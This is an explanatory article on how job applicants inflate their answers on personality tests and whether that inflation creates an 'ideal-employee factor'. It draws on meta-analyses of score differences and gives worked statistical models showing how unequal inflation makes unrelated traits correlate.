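# Applicant faking and the ideal-employee factor in personality testing

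## What do personality tests measure, and what counts as faking?

Many employers ask job applicants to fill in a personality test, a questionnaire on which people describe their own habits, feelings and dealings with others. The scores can help predict how well someone will do in a job, but applicants know that a favourable self-description may get them hired. Applicant faking means deliberately exaggerating one's good qualities in this situation.

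One claim in research on faking is that applicants present themselves favourably on all the desirable traits at once when a job is at stake, so that traits which correlate only weakly in anonymous research correlate strongly. Statistical analysis of their answers then finds an extra factor, the "ideal-employee factor", which links desirable statements about quite different traits. *Responding to personality tests in a selection context* (Kelhe, Kleinmann and colleagues, 2012) traces the name to a 1993 study by Schmit and Ryan. Higher scores alone would not support the claim, because it concerns how answers correlate with one another.

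### From answers to a trait score

Most inventories consist of short statements. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of them, and its sample questionnaire has fifty, ten for each of five traits. For example, "Am always prepared" and "Leave my belongings around" are conscientiousness items, and "Take time out for others" is an agreeableness item. Respondents rate each statement on a five-point scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate".

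The IPIP scoring rules turn these answers into numbers. Where agreement indicates more of the trait, "Very Inaccurate" earns 1 point and "Very Accurate" earns 5. Where agreement indicates less of it, the points run the other way. So a respondent who answers "Moderately Accurate" to "Am always prepared" gets 4 points, and one who answers "Very Inaccurate" to "Leave my belongings around" gets 5. The sum over the ten conscientiousness statements, which must lie between 10 and 50, is the conscientiousness score. (Some inventories take the average instead.)

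The scoring is the same whether or not the answers are true, so the test relies on its instructions to elicit honest ones. Respondents are told to describe themselves "as you generally are now, not as you wish to be in the future" and are promised confidentiality. An employer who plans to read the results can't make the same promise.

The IPIP questionnaire measures the Big Five, the broad traits that most inventories assess. Conscientiousness covers order, diligence and care. Emotional stability is calm under strain, and many researchers score its opposite, neuroticism. Agreeableness is warmth and consideration, extraversion is sociability and ease in company, and openness is imagination and an interest in ideas.

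Several studies of applicants use HEXACO, a six-trait alternative that adds honesty-humility. According to Lee and Ashton in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, people who score high on this trait avoid manipulating others for gain and feel little temptation to break rules. *Assessing the Power of the HEXACO to Predict Professional Burnout* reproduces one of the test's statements, which begins "I wouldn't use flattery to get a raise or promotion at work". An applicant who falsely agrees with this statement to get a job is doing something similar to using flattery to get a promotion.

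HEXACO's agreeableness and emotionality are roughly rotated versions of Big Five agreeableness and neuroticism, according to *Connectedness to Nature and to Humanity*, while honesty-humility has no direct counterpart among the five. In HEXACO, a quick temper counts against agreeableness. Emotionality includes fear and worry but also empathy and attachment to others, so it is less obvious which end of the scale an employer would prefer.

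### Correlations, factors and loadings

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together across people. At 0, knowing someone's answer to one statement doesn't help predict their answer to the other with a straight-line rule. A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from a pattern of correlations. A loading is the strength of the link between the factor and one answer or scale.

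Among the IPIP statements, "Am always prepared" and "Like order" measure conscientiousness, while "Take time out for others" and "Have a soft heart" measure agreeableness. If answers correlate within each pair but not across the pairs, two factors, one for each trait, account for all the correlations. Suppose instead that answers also correlate across the pairs, most strongly between being prepared and taking time for others, perhaps the two statements that look best on a job application. Two uncorrelated factors can no longer reproduce the data.

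One remedy is a bifactor model, which adds a factor common to all the statements. Each statement then has two loadings, as *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* explains for language tests: one on the common factor and one on the factor for its own group. In symbols, with *G* for the common factor, *C* for conscientiousness and *A* for agreeableness, the answers to the first and the third statement are

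x₁ = a₁G + b₁C + e₁

x₃ = a₃G + b₃A + e₃

Here *a* is a statement's loading on the common factor, *b* is its loading on its own trait, and *e* is what neither factor explains. The loadings below are invented for illustration.

| Statement | Own trait | Loading on own trait (b) | Loading on common factor (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Am always prepared | Conscientiousness | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2. Like order | Conscientiousness | 0.6 | 0.2 |
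| 3. Take time out for others | Agreeableness | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4. Have a soft heart | Agreeableness | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the factors are uncorrelated and every variable has a variance of 1, the correlation between two statements from different traits is the product of their common loadings. For statements 1 and 3 that is a₁a₃ = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and for statements 2 and 4 it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Two statements from the same trait also load on that trait, so statements 1 and 2 correlate at a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ = 0.10 + 0.36 = 0.46. Without the common factor, the correlations would be 0.36 within a trait and 0 across traits.

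There is a simpler remedy, which is to drop the common factor and let conscientiousness and agreeableness correlate. It does not work for these numbers. With equal trait loadings it gives all four cross-trait pairs the same correlation, and loadings unequal enough to match the pattern would have to exceed 1 for statements 1 and 3, which is impossible when the variances are 1. The two models therefore differ in what they imply about single statements, even where they agree that the traits as a whole go together. This is why Anglim, Morse and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Job Applicants to Non-applicants Using an Item-level Bifactor Model*, worked with individual items: scores for whole traits, or even for bundles of items, can hide differences in how good the items look. (Their model is more flexible than the example, since it also lets the trait factors correlate. It also has far more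 to go on: four statements yield six correlations, too few to estimate eight loadings.)

The algebra doesn't determine what *G* means. Researchers call it an evaluative factor when its loadings rise with the statements' social desirability, meaning how good it looks to agree with them. Checking this requires outside evidence, such as separate ratings of how good each statement looks.

A common factor also appears in the answers of people who are not applying for jobs. Some psychologists interpret it as a general factor of personality, a single factor above the broad traits with the desirable pole of each trait at its high end. The Big Five are correlated even in ordinary samples, with an average correlation of 0.23, ignoring signs, in one meta-analysis cited by Anglim and colleagues. Hengartner, van der Linden and Dunkel (2017), in *Establishing the Substantive Interpretation of the GFP by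 Considering Evidence from Research*, argue that the factor is a real trait, social effectiveness, and point out that peers rate high scorers as more likeable and popular. A mere habit of choosing the flattering answer would not easily explain those ratings. But when Bäckström and colleagues reworded items in neutral terms, the average loading on the general factor dropped from 0.56 to 0.09, and a real trait ought to survive a change of wording. The factor may also owe much to the statistical method. Richardson, Bates and colleagues (2025), in *Are Higher-Order Constructs in Evolutionary Psychology Attributable to Omitted Cross-Loading Bias?*, let every item load on every trait in data from 1,791 American adults. The correlations between traits shrank, and most of the neuroticism items barely loaded on a general factor. The dispute remains open, and the factor may well reflect both a trait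 and a habit of answering. A common factor in applicants' answers is therefore not in itself evidence of faking.

### Favourable answers and the reasons for them

Social desirability can describe both test items and people. An item is desirable to the degree that agreeing with it looks good. A person's social desirability is their tendency to choose answers that look good. Anglim and colleagues' definition leaves open whether that tendency reflects character or bias.

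Agreeing more strongly with a statement does not always make an applicant look better. In *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, Seitz, Spengler and Meiser (2025) contrast "I am well-organized", where stronger agreement is more desirable, with "I am talkative", where an answer near the middle of the scale can be the most desirable. They also distinguish favourable answering from response styles, such as a preference for the ends or the midpoint of the scale. A response style affects answers regardless of a statement's content, whereas favourable answering depends on the content and on what is desirable in the situation.

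Suppose an applicant marks "Am always prepared" as "Very Accurate", but would have marked it "Moderately Accurate" in an anonymous survey. Her score is one point higher than it would be with nothing at stake, a difference called score inflation, whatever its cause. She may know that the lower answer is nearer the truth and exaggerate to impress the employer, which is faking, or what psychologists also call impression management. Or she may have come to believe the higher answer, which is self-deception. Someone who always thinks too well of herself will also do so in the anonymous survey, so comparing her two scores will show no inflation. Self-deception adds to the difference only to the extent that the prospect of a job increases it.

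She may also have understood the question differently. Perhaps she is always prepared at work but less so at home, and in a job application she takes the statement to be about work. Her higher answer is then honest. Klehe and colleagues go further, suggesting that people in anonymous research describe themselves as they would to a stranger, while applicants picture the ideal employee and fit their answers to that picture. This may be a conscious decision, they say, or an unconscious process in which applicants imagine themselves succeeding in the job.

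Researchers can measure inflation by subtracting one score from another, but they can't tell the motive from the result, because the same increase can have several explanations. For decades they tried to catch faking with special scales of improbable virtues, such as always picking up other people's litter. Both liars and unusually scrupulous people claim such virtues, and Seitz and colleagues note that correcting trait scores with these scales removes a good deal of real information about personality. Studies in which people talk aloud while they answer provide better evidence of motive. Anglim and colleagues use these studies, along with studies of changes in individual scores, to distinguish honest responders from slight fakers, who start from an honest answer and improve it, and extreme fakers, who answer mostly according to what looks good.

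A statistical rule can label people as fakers because their scores are unusually inflated, without showing their motive. Anglim and colleagues applied such a rule to people who had taken a personality test twice. It labelled people as faking if their earlier scores were well above those predicted from their later scores on at least two of four desirable traits. With the cut-off at one standard deviation of the prediction error, it labelled 30.0% of applicants and 3.5% of non-applicants as faking. With the cut-off at 1.7 standard deviations, it labelled 7.3% of applicants and no non-applicants. The researcher chooses the cut-off, and so decides how much inflation counts as faking.

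### Four ways to make the comparison

The most common comparison is between job applicants and people who take the test for research. Researchers usually measure the gap with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, so a *d* of 1 means that the average applicant scores one standard deviation higher. Anglim and colleagues compared 1,613 people who had applied for a range of jobs through an Australian consultancy with 1,613 of the firm's contacts, who answered confidentially for a chance to win travel vouchers. The applicants had real stakes, and the samples were large enough to study correlations in detail. But the groups consisted of different people, and matching them on age and gender could not guarantee that they had similar personalities.

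Other researchers compare applicants with incumbents, people who already hold a job. Seitz and colleagues analysed answers from 3,046 applicants and then applied their model to incumbents who took the test with little at stake. Incumbents may resemble applicants in occupation more closely than the general public does. But employers chose them and they stayed, which can distort comparisons used to study the ideal-employee factor. If employers hire conscientious and stable people, incumbents will differ less from one another on those traits, and a narrower spread tends to weaken correlations. Applicants could then show stronger correlations than incumbents without anyone faking.

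Testing the same people twice, once for a job and once for research, removes the effect of fixed differences between people. Anglim and colleagues had follow-up answers from 260 of the applicants and 347 of the non-applicants, on average 1.6 years later and with nothing at stake for either group. Across the four traits on which applicants had stood out, the average gap between the groups fell from a *d* of 0.81 to 0.15. Most of the original gap therefore came from the testing situation rather than from lasting differences between the groups, although applicants still scored somewhat higher on agreeableness. The design has weaknesses, because people can change between the two tests, those who agree to a second one may be unusual, and this study used a different questionnaire the second time. A fall in someone's score also doesn't show whether they had been lying, flattering themselves or thinking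 of how they behave at work.

Researchers know the motive for faking only when they supply it themselves by telling people to fake. In an experiment by MacCann, whose data Anglim and colleagues reused, 185 university students completed a HEXACO questionnaire twice, in varying order, once under the standard instructions and once with the aim of getting a job they wanted. Such an experiment shows which answers people believe employers want and how far they can raise their scores. It cannot establish how many real applicants exaggerate, or by how much, because the students were all told to do it and risked nothing. Klehe and colleagues note that people faking in the laboratory often raise their scores considerably on all of the Big Five, whereas real applicants do so mainly on conscientiousness and emotional stability. A common factor that appears under instructions to fake may therefore be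 much weaker, or absent, among real applicants.

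## How much do applicants raise their scores, and on which traits?

An ideal-employee factor can exist only if applicants improve their answers on several traits at once. The average score on each of those traits should then be higher when a job is at stake. It usually is, but the size of the increase varies a great deal by trait.

### Applicants compared with non-applicants

*A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. On average, applicants scored higher on conscientiousness (Cohen's *d* = 0.45) and emotional stability (0.44). The differences were much smaller for agreeableness (0.16, a figure that Anglim and colleagues report), openness (0.13) and extraversion (0.11).

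Because *d* is measured in standard deviations, researchers can use it to combine results from questionnaires with different scales. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a *d* of 0.45 puts the average applicant above 67% of non-applicants, and a *d* of 0.11 puts her above 54%, where 50% would mean no difference. On an IPIP scale running from 10 to 50, with an assumed standard deviation of 6 points, the two gaps are 2.7 and 0.7 points.

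Birkeland and colleagues list four traits on which applicants scored significantly higher. Agreeableness isn't one of them, even though its average gap is larger than those for openness and extraversion. This can happen because significance also depends on how many people took part and how closely the studies agree. Applicants probably described themselves as slightly more agreeable, but the evidence for this is weaker.

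The averages also hide differences between jobs. For some jobs, such as sales, the order of the traits by score increase changed substantially, and Birkeland and colleagues infer that applicants distort their answers most on traits that look relevant to the job. For example, someone applying to sell cars has more reason to claim to enjoy company than someone applying to check invoices. The small average for extraversion may therefore combine large increases in some jobs with none in others.

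The size of the difference also depends on the questionnaire. Tests that measure the Big Five directly showed substantially larger differences than tests that measure them indirectly. On the HEXACO, Anglim and colleagues found the largest difference, 1.06, on agreeableness, which the HEXACO defines differently from the Big Five. On forced-choice tests, where respondents choose between statements, Cao (2019) estimated overall inflation at only 0.06.

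### Faking on instruction

Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, cite dozens of studies showing that people can fake and that they do so when the stakes are high, but how much they can fake is a separate question from how much they do. Viswesvaran and Ones (1999), in *Meta-Analyses of Fakability Estimates*, combined experiments that compared honest answers with answers given under instructions to "fake good". An earlier meta-analysis by Ones, Viswesvaran and Korbin (1995), which Rosse cites in research on real applicants, put the effect of instructed faking at nearly half a standard deviation. Birkeland and colleagues found smaller differences among real applicants than Viswesvaran and Ones had found in experiments, and Birkeland and colleagues' five figures average 0.26.

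Instructed faking also changes scores more evenly across traits. In MacCann's (2013) experiment, students' extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness scores each rose by about one standard deviation when they answered with a job in mind. Honesty-humility and openness rose by about half a standard deviation, and emotionality fell by about half, presumably because the students thought an employer would prefer someone with fewer fears and worries. The largest of these changes is about twice the smallest, compared with four times among Birkeland and colleagues' real applicants, whose extraversion scores hardly differ from those of non-applicants.

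A model of faking in job interviews by Levashina and Campion (2006) helps to explain the difference. In this model, which *Testing personality in student selection* (Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer, 2025) uses, people fake only if they have the capacity, the willingness and the opportunity. An experimenter who tells everyone to fake supplies the willingness, so the results mostly reflect capacity. Suppose every applicant could raise her conscientiousness score by one standard deviation, but only a quarter chose to. The average would rise by 0.25 standard deviations, whereas it would rise by one standard deviation if the same people were told to fake in an experiment.

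The instructions may also explain why the increases are so even across traits. A student who has to impress an imaginary employer has little reason to raise only some of her scores. A real applicant may think that a trait doesn't matter for the job, or that too much of it would count against her.

### The same people tested twice

Birkeland and colleagues compared different groups of people, whose personalities may have differed from the start. Hu and Connelly (2021) avoided this problem in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* by combining 20 studies in which the same people took a test both as applicants and with little at stake. Scores were moderately higher when people took the test as applicants. ITB Academic Tests reports the effects as about 0.59 for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion.

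The figure for extraversion is four times Birkeland and colleagues' 0.11. If some of the non-applicants in the older studies already worked in sales or other sociable jobs, they may have been more outgoing than the applicants to begin with, and comparing the two groups would understate the increase. The two meta-analyses also cover different jobs and tests. Either way, the finding that applicants barely raise extraversion comes from comparing different people, and it looks doubtful given the results from people who took the test twice.

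Hu and Connelly also found that scores varied slightly less in high-stakes settings, as one would expect if many applicants move towards the favourable end of the scale. Rank-order consistency is the degree to which people keep their places relative to one another when they retake a test. If everyone gained three points, nobody's place would change. Hu and Connelly report stronger rank-order consistency in high-stakes settings, so the ranking does not simply become random when a job is at stake. But in studies where people took the high-stakes test first, scores rose more and consistency was weaker, which suggests that people inflated their scores by unequal amounts.

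The reason the order of the tests matters is uncertain, but people who have already given frank answers may be reluctant to contradict them when they apply.

Weissenbacher and colleagues used the low-stakes-first order with people applying to train as teachers in Austria. During registration, applicants could take part in an online study that had no effect on their admission. Weeks or months later they sat the compulsory entrance exam, which included a longer version of the same personality questionnaire. The researchers matched the two sets of answers through codes the applicants had made up, and compared only the four or five items per trait that appeared both times. The final sample was 448 people, about three quarters of them women.

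All five traits rose on the five-point scale. Emotional stability went up from 3.48 to 3.97, while no other trait rose by more than 0.14. The published *d* values are 0.92 for emotional stability (0.94 in the abstract), 0.33 for openness, 0.30 for conscientiousness, 0.29 for extraversion and 0.19 for agreeableness. These values are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, so they are not directly comparable with Birkeland and colleagues' figures, which are based on the standard deviation of the scores. The values in the Austrian column below, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, are also based on the standard deviation of the scores.

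| Trait | Applicants and non-applicants (Birkeland and colleagues) | Same applicants tested twice (Weissenbacher and colleagues) | Students asked to fake (MacCann, HEXACO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.45 | 0.29 | about 1 |
| Emotional stability | 0.44 | 0.77 | about 0.5 (lower emotionality) |
| Agreeableness | 0.16 | 0.19 | about 1 |
| Openness | 0.13 | 0.28 | about 0.5 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.23 | about 1 |

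Weissenbacher and colleagues conclude that conscientiousness appears less prone to faking than emotional stability. But these applicants already rated themselves 4.30 out of 5 on conscientiousness with nothing at stake, so they could gain only 0.70 points, compared with 1.52 on emotional stability. This limit makes conscientiousness look more resistant to faking than it may be in a group with lower initial scores. It doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because the applicants gained about a third of the available points on emotional stability and a fifth on conscientiousness.

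Applicants may have inflated their first set of answers too. Even in the voluntary study, they scored about half a standard deviation higher on every trait than an ordinary student sample. Future teachers may really be more outgoing and emotionally stable than other students, but some applicants may also have doubted that the first questionnaire was separate from the exam. If they inflated their answers for that reason, the study underestimates the increase.

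### Who inflates?

To find out which applicants inflated their scores most, Weissenbacher and colleagues predicted each exam score from the earlier score on the same trait, then measured faking as the actual score minus the predicted one. A positive difference meant that an applicant scored higher at the exam than was typical of those who had started at the same level.

More intelligent applicants inflated their conscientiousness and emotional stability scores more, by about 0.14 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intelligence. Men inflated emotional stability more than women did, and older applicants inflated extraversion less. These effects were all small. Personal characteristics, motives and beliefs about the exam together explained between 2.7% and 6.7% of the variation in inflation, depending on the trait.

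Applicants who started out more conscientious inflated their emotional stability scores more, and those who started out more emotionally stable inflated their conscientiousness scores more. Weissenbacher and colleagues had expected both groups to fake less, in line with an earlier study of students by McFarland and Ryan (2000). They suggest that such people may be better at seeing what the situation calls for, or that the ambitious side of conscientiousness encourages faking while the dutiful side discourages it.

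Measurement error could produce part of the same result. Four or five items measure a trait only roughly, so two applicants with equal early scores for conscientiousness may not be equally conscientious. If the traits are correlated, the one who also scored as more stable is probably more conscientious, and her exam score would tend to be higher even if neither had faked. Measurement error also limits how much of the variation any study of this kind can explain, so the low percentages don't prove that inflation is haphazard.

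The applicants' motives and beliefs about the exam added almost nothing to the prediction. Nearly all of them rated passing as very important (4.78 out of 5 on average), which left little variation to study. Applicants who considered a trait important for teachers did not inflate their scores on it more than others did. That is surprising given Birkeland and colleagues' finding about sales jobs, but these applicants rated the relevance of whole traits. In an earlier study of applicants for teacher education, Krammer (2020) asked about the relevance of single items and did find a link.

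### How many applicants inflate, and why not more?

In *Do applicants fake?* (2007), researchers asked people who had taken a personality test when applying for a job to retake it honestly. Between 30% and 50% had raised their scores as applicants, depending on the confidence interval used.

People's scores vary by chance from one test to the next, so the choice of interval affects how many applicants count as inflating. On a hypothetical scale with a standard deviation of 6 points and a reliability of 0.8 (meaning that four fifths of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people), the typical error in a score is 6 × √(1 − 0.8), or about 2.7 points. One rule might count an applicant as inflating if her score lies above a 95% interval around her honest score, which means more than 5.3 points above it. Since both scores contain error, about 8% of people who had not inflated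 would still exceed this limit by chance. With a 68% interval, the limit falls to 2.7 points and about 24% would exceed it. This problem is general, so a count of inflated scores is hard to interpret without a similar count for people who had nothing to gain either time, such as the non-applicants whom Anglim and colleagues tested twice.

Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests, reports a much lower figure. Its paper *Can Job Applicants Fake Personality Tests?* describes 5,000 rejected applicants who retook a test after six months. Only 5% had significantly different scores, and about half of those differences were improvements. But these people were apparently applying for a job both times, so anyone who exaggerated equally on each occasion would show no change. We therefore can't tell from this result how many exaggerated.

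Even people who inflate their scores rarely choose the most favorable answer every time. Some applicants interviewed by König, Merz and Trauffer (2012) thought employers might prefer answers in the middle of the scale, because extreme ones could look obstinate. Others believed the test checked their consistency, so after answering one item honestly they might hesitate to exaggerate on a similar one.

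*What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored?* (König and Jansen, 2017) tested whether correcting such beliefs would increase faking. In the study, 187 Swiss management assistants imagined applying for a job whose advertisement called for all of the Big Five. Everyone was told that "strongly agree" was the best answer to an item describing a desirable trait. About half were also told that testers simply average the items for each trait, after reversing the negative ones. The best 5% would receive 50 Swiss francs. Half an hour later, they all took the test again and answered honestly.

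The short explanation of the scoring increased faking by a *d* of 0.48 on conscientiousness and by about 0.3 on extraversion and agreeableness. The effects on emotional stability and openness were small and not statistically significant. Few people reached the maximum score on any trait. In the informed group, 12 of 93 reached it on conscientiousness and three on emotional stability, and nobody did on the other three traits. In the uninformed group, two of 94 reached it on conscientiousness and nobody did on any other trait.

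Participants therefore held back only partly because they did not know how the test was scored. König and Jansen suggest that some may have thought it wrong to fake, and that the Swiss may fake less than other nationalities. The situation was also imaginary, so participants had less to gain than real applicants. Real applicants probably also hold back because they fear being caught. ITB Academic Tests cites a meta-analysis by Moon and colleagues (2025) in which warnings reduced faking by *d* = 0.31.

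Holding back on some traits may even be a good strategy. Weissenbacher and colleagues suggest that their applicants may have thought it unwise to look too outgoing for university study. An applicant who scores below the maximum on extraversion may be matching her idea of the ideal employee.

### Do the traits rise together?

Average scores on all of the Big Five tend to rise when something is at stake, but by different amounts. In comparisons between applicants and non-applicants, emotional stability and conscientiousness usually rise most, though the order changes with the job and the questionnaire. Many individual applicants show no clear increase.

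The ideal-employee factor depends on whether the people who raise one trait also raise the others, which these averages don't show. If half of all applicants raise only conscientiousness by 0.9 standard deviations, and the other half raise only emotional stability by the same amount, both averages rise by 0.45. The averages also rise by 0.45 if half the applicants raise both traits by 0.9 and the rest raise neither, but only in this second case would faking push the traits towards a common factor. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by testing the same real applicants twice, which Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, still urge them to do more often and with larger samples.

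## How can faking make unrelated traits correlate?

When half of applicants raise both their conscientiousness and emotional stability scores by 0.9 standard deviations and the rest raise neither, the two scores correlate even if the traits are unrelated. Applicants who score high on conscientiousness are more likely to have inflated their scores, so they are also more likely to score high on emotional stability. An ideal-employee factor could arise in the same way across all the desirable traits, but only if people differ in how much they inflate.

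### When some people inflate more than others

Let tⱼ be the score a person would get on trait j with nothing at stake. Let f be how much she inflates her answers in general, and λⱼ how strongly this inflation affects scale j. Her score as an applicant is then

xⱼ = tⱼ + λⱼ f

The covariance of two scores is the average product of their distances from their own means. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. For scales j and k, the covariance has four parts:

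Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) = Cov(tⱼ, tₖ) + λₖ Cov(tⱼ, f) + λⱼ Cov(tₖ, f) + λⱼ λₖ Var(f)

If inflation is independent of the traits, the two middle parts are 0, which leaves

Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) = Cov(tⱼ, tₖ) + λⱼ λₖ Var(f)

Inflation adds the last term. Var(f), the variance of f, measures how much people differ in their inflation. If everyone inflates equally, Var(f) is 0, so the averages rise but the correlations don't change.

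In the opening example, f is 0.9 for half the applicants and 0 for the rest, and both λs are 1. The average of f is 0.45 and each applicant's f is 0.45 away from it, so Var(f) = 0.45² = 0.2025. If the true traits are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 1.2025, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.2025 / 1.2025, or about 0.17. If all the applicants had raised both scores by 0.45 instead, the averages would be the same and the correlation would be 0.

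If half the applicants instead raise only their conscientiousness scores by 0.9 and the other half raise only their emotional stability scores by the same amount, anyone who inflates more than average on one scale inflates less than average on the other. The unrelated traits then appear negatively related, with a covariance of −0.2025 and a correlation of about −0.17. A single f can't describe this case, because each person inflates the two scores by different amounts. If applicants decided whether to inflate each score independently of the other, the correlation would stay at 0.

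When one f affects several scales, it adds λⱼλₖVar(f) to the covariance of each pair, just as a common factor does in a bifactor model. If three scales have λs of 1, 1 and 0.5 and Var(f) is 0.2, f adds 0.2 to the covariance of the first two scales and 0.1 to that of each other pair. A factor analysis could therefore pick up f as a common factor, with the highest loadings on the scales that people inflate most. Neither such a factor nor a rise in scores is enough to identify the motive.

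Adding a constant to a score only roughly describes how real respondents fake, because they choose among a few answer options. Seitz and colleagues therefore simulated answers to a questionnaire with five traits, ten statements per trait and a seven-point scale. In some conditions they gave faking about as much influence on the answers as the traits had. When they analysed these answers without allowing for faking, they overestimated the correlations between the traits. The overestimation persisted in samples of up to 3,000 simulated people, and allowing for response styles reduced it only slightly. Adding a dimension for faking removed it. Because the researchers put the faking into the data themselves, the simulation confirms that the mechanism works on rating scales, but not that real applicants behave this way.

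### Moving part of the way to an ideal

An applicant who already scores near the top has less reason to raise her score than one who scores near the bottom. A more realistic model gives each applicant an ideal score, c, and lets her move a fraction b of the distance from her own level towards it:

xⱼ = tⱼ + b(c − tⱼ)

Someone with b = 0 answers honestly, and someone with b = 1 gives the ideal answer whatever her personality. The formula can also be written as xⱼ = (1 − b)tⱼ + bc, where b is the weight she puts on the ideal and 1 − b is the weight she puts on her own personality. Anglim and colleagues mention a similar explanation for stronger correlations among applicants, which is that they give more weight to how good an item looks and less to what it measures.

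In a hypothetical example, two uncorrelated traits each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The ideal employee scores 2 on both, which is two standard deviations above average. Half the applicants have b = 0 and half have b = 0.5, regardless of their traits.

In the honest half, each score equals the true trait t, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. In the other half, each score is 0.5t + 1, so its mean is 1 and its variance is 0.5² × 1 = 0.25. The traits are uncorrelated, so the two scores are also uncorrelated within each half.

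The correlation appears when the halves are put together:

- The overall mean is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5.
- The overall variance is the average variance within the halves plus the variance between their means. The means lie 0.5 either side of the overall mean, so this is (1 + 0.25) / 2 + 0.5² = 0.625 + 0.25 = 0.875.
- The covariance within the halves is 0. Between them it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the half with the higher mean on one scale also has the higher mean on the other.
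- The correlation is 0.25 / 0.875, or about 0.29.

If everyone has b = 0.5, all the scores are 0.5t + 1. The mean rises by 1, twice as much as before, and the variance falls to 0.25, but the correlation is 0. The correlation comes from mixing people who inflate their scores with people who don't. The table shows how the result changes with the share of applicants who move halfway to the ideal.

| Share who move halfway | Mean | Variance | Correlation |
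|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1.015 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.985 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.685 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.415 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.250 | 0 |

As more applicants inflate their scores, the mean rises steadily, but the correlation peaks when about two thirds of them inflate and then drops back to 0. A study could therefore find a large rise in scores and little change in the correlations because its applicants had inflated to a similar degree. König and colleagues (2011), cited in *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* (Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues, 2024), estimated that 32% of American applicants exaggerate their good qualities, using a survey method that relies on chance to conceal each person's answer. In the model, that share would produce a correlation of about 0.22.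 That correlation depends heavily on the assumed ideal and on the assumption that everyone who inflates moves exactly halfway to that ideal.

Traits usually correlate a little even without faking. The average correlation among the Big Five in ordinary samples is 0.23. If that is the true correlation, the covariance within the two halves averages 0.625 × 0.23, or 0.14. Adding 0.25 and dividing by 0.875 gives a correlation of 0.45.

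The two models also make different predictions about the spread of scores. If people add amounts unrelated to their traits, the variance can only rise or stay the same, but if they move towards an ideal, it can fall, as it often does among real applicants.

### What weakens the effect

The ideal may be higher for some traits than for others. If it is cⱼ on one scale and cₖ on another, inflation adds cⱼcₖVar(b) to their covariance. In the worked example, both ideals are 2 and Var(b) is 0.25² = 0.0625, so the added covariance is 2 × 2 × 0.0625 = 0.25, as before. The added covariance shrinks as the ideals move closer to the average, and it is negative if they lie on opposite sides of it.

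An applicant can't score above the top of the scale, which can limit how much faking makes traits correlate. If the honest average is only one standard deviation below the top, the ideal can be no higher than 1. If half the applicants move halfway to that ideal, the added covariance is 0.0625, the variance is 0.6875, and the correlation is only 0.09. This may well happen on scales where people already rate themselves highly, as the future teachers studied by Weissenbacher and colleagues did on conscientiousness. But the correlation can still be high if many applicants get top scores on both scales while many others answer honestly. If the ideal is a top score of 2 and half the applicants reach it on both scales while the rest answer honestly, the covariance is 1, the variance is 1.5, and the correlation is 0.67.

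Moving halfway to the ideal raises low scores more than high ones. A person at −1 gains 1.5, while a person at +1 gains 0.5. This narrows the spread of scores but doesn't remove the correlation, because the same people inflate on both scales. If the inflating half added 1 to each score instead, the correlation would be lower, at 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20.

The effect weakens if it is mainly people with low true levels who inflate their scores, because the two middle parts of the covariance in the first model then become negative. Suppose half the applicants add 1 to both scores, so that Var(f) is 0.25. If f has a correlation of −0.25 with each trait, each middle part is −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125. Together they cancel Var(f), and the scores remain uncorrelated even though both averages have risen by 0.5.

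When Seitz and colleagues modelled the answers of applicants for finance apprenticeships, however, they estimated positive correlations between faking and all of the Big Five, from 0.26 for emotional stability to 0.58 for agreeableness. If people with more of the desirable traits also inflate their answers more, the middle parts are positive and the scores correlate even more strongly. This is hard to establish because a real trait and a tendency to fake both push most answers in the same direction. Seitz and colleagues recovered such correlations accurately in simulated data, but the simulated faking followed the pattern their model assumes.

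Some items have their best answer in the middle. Suppose applicants think an employer wants someone of average talkativeness, so the ideal is 0. Quiet applicants will claim to talk more than they do, and talkative ones will claim to talk less. The average doesn't move even though they are all faking, and their faking on talkativeness adds nothing to its covariance with conscientiousness. If the ideal is below average, the added covariance is negative.

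Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues report that desirability generally rose with agreement for most items, 87.5% in one test and 94.5% in another. The top answer may still not have looked best on all of these items, because desirability can rise across most of the scale and dip at the end. Questionnaire writers could include more items that don't follow this pattern. For an experiment with an imaginary application for a leadership post, Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues rewrote items from a Big Five questionnaire so that having more of a trait didn't always look better. Someone who fakes on a scale that mixes both kinds of item raises some answers and lowers others, so her total may change very little. Faking would then add little to the scale's correlation with other scales that faking inflates.

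Dunlop, Telford and Morrison (2012), in *Not too little, but not too much*, asked people to judge how desirable a hypothetical applicant would be for one of four jobs, based only on which of five options the applicant had chosen in response to a personality item. Participants generally rated the extreme option on the favourable side highest, but barely above the option next to it. They rated the neutral option much lower. So an applicant gains a lot by moving from neutral to mild agreement and very little by going further. This may be another reason why people who inflate their scores so rarely reach the maximum.

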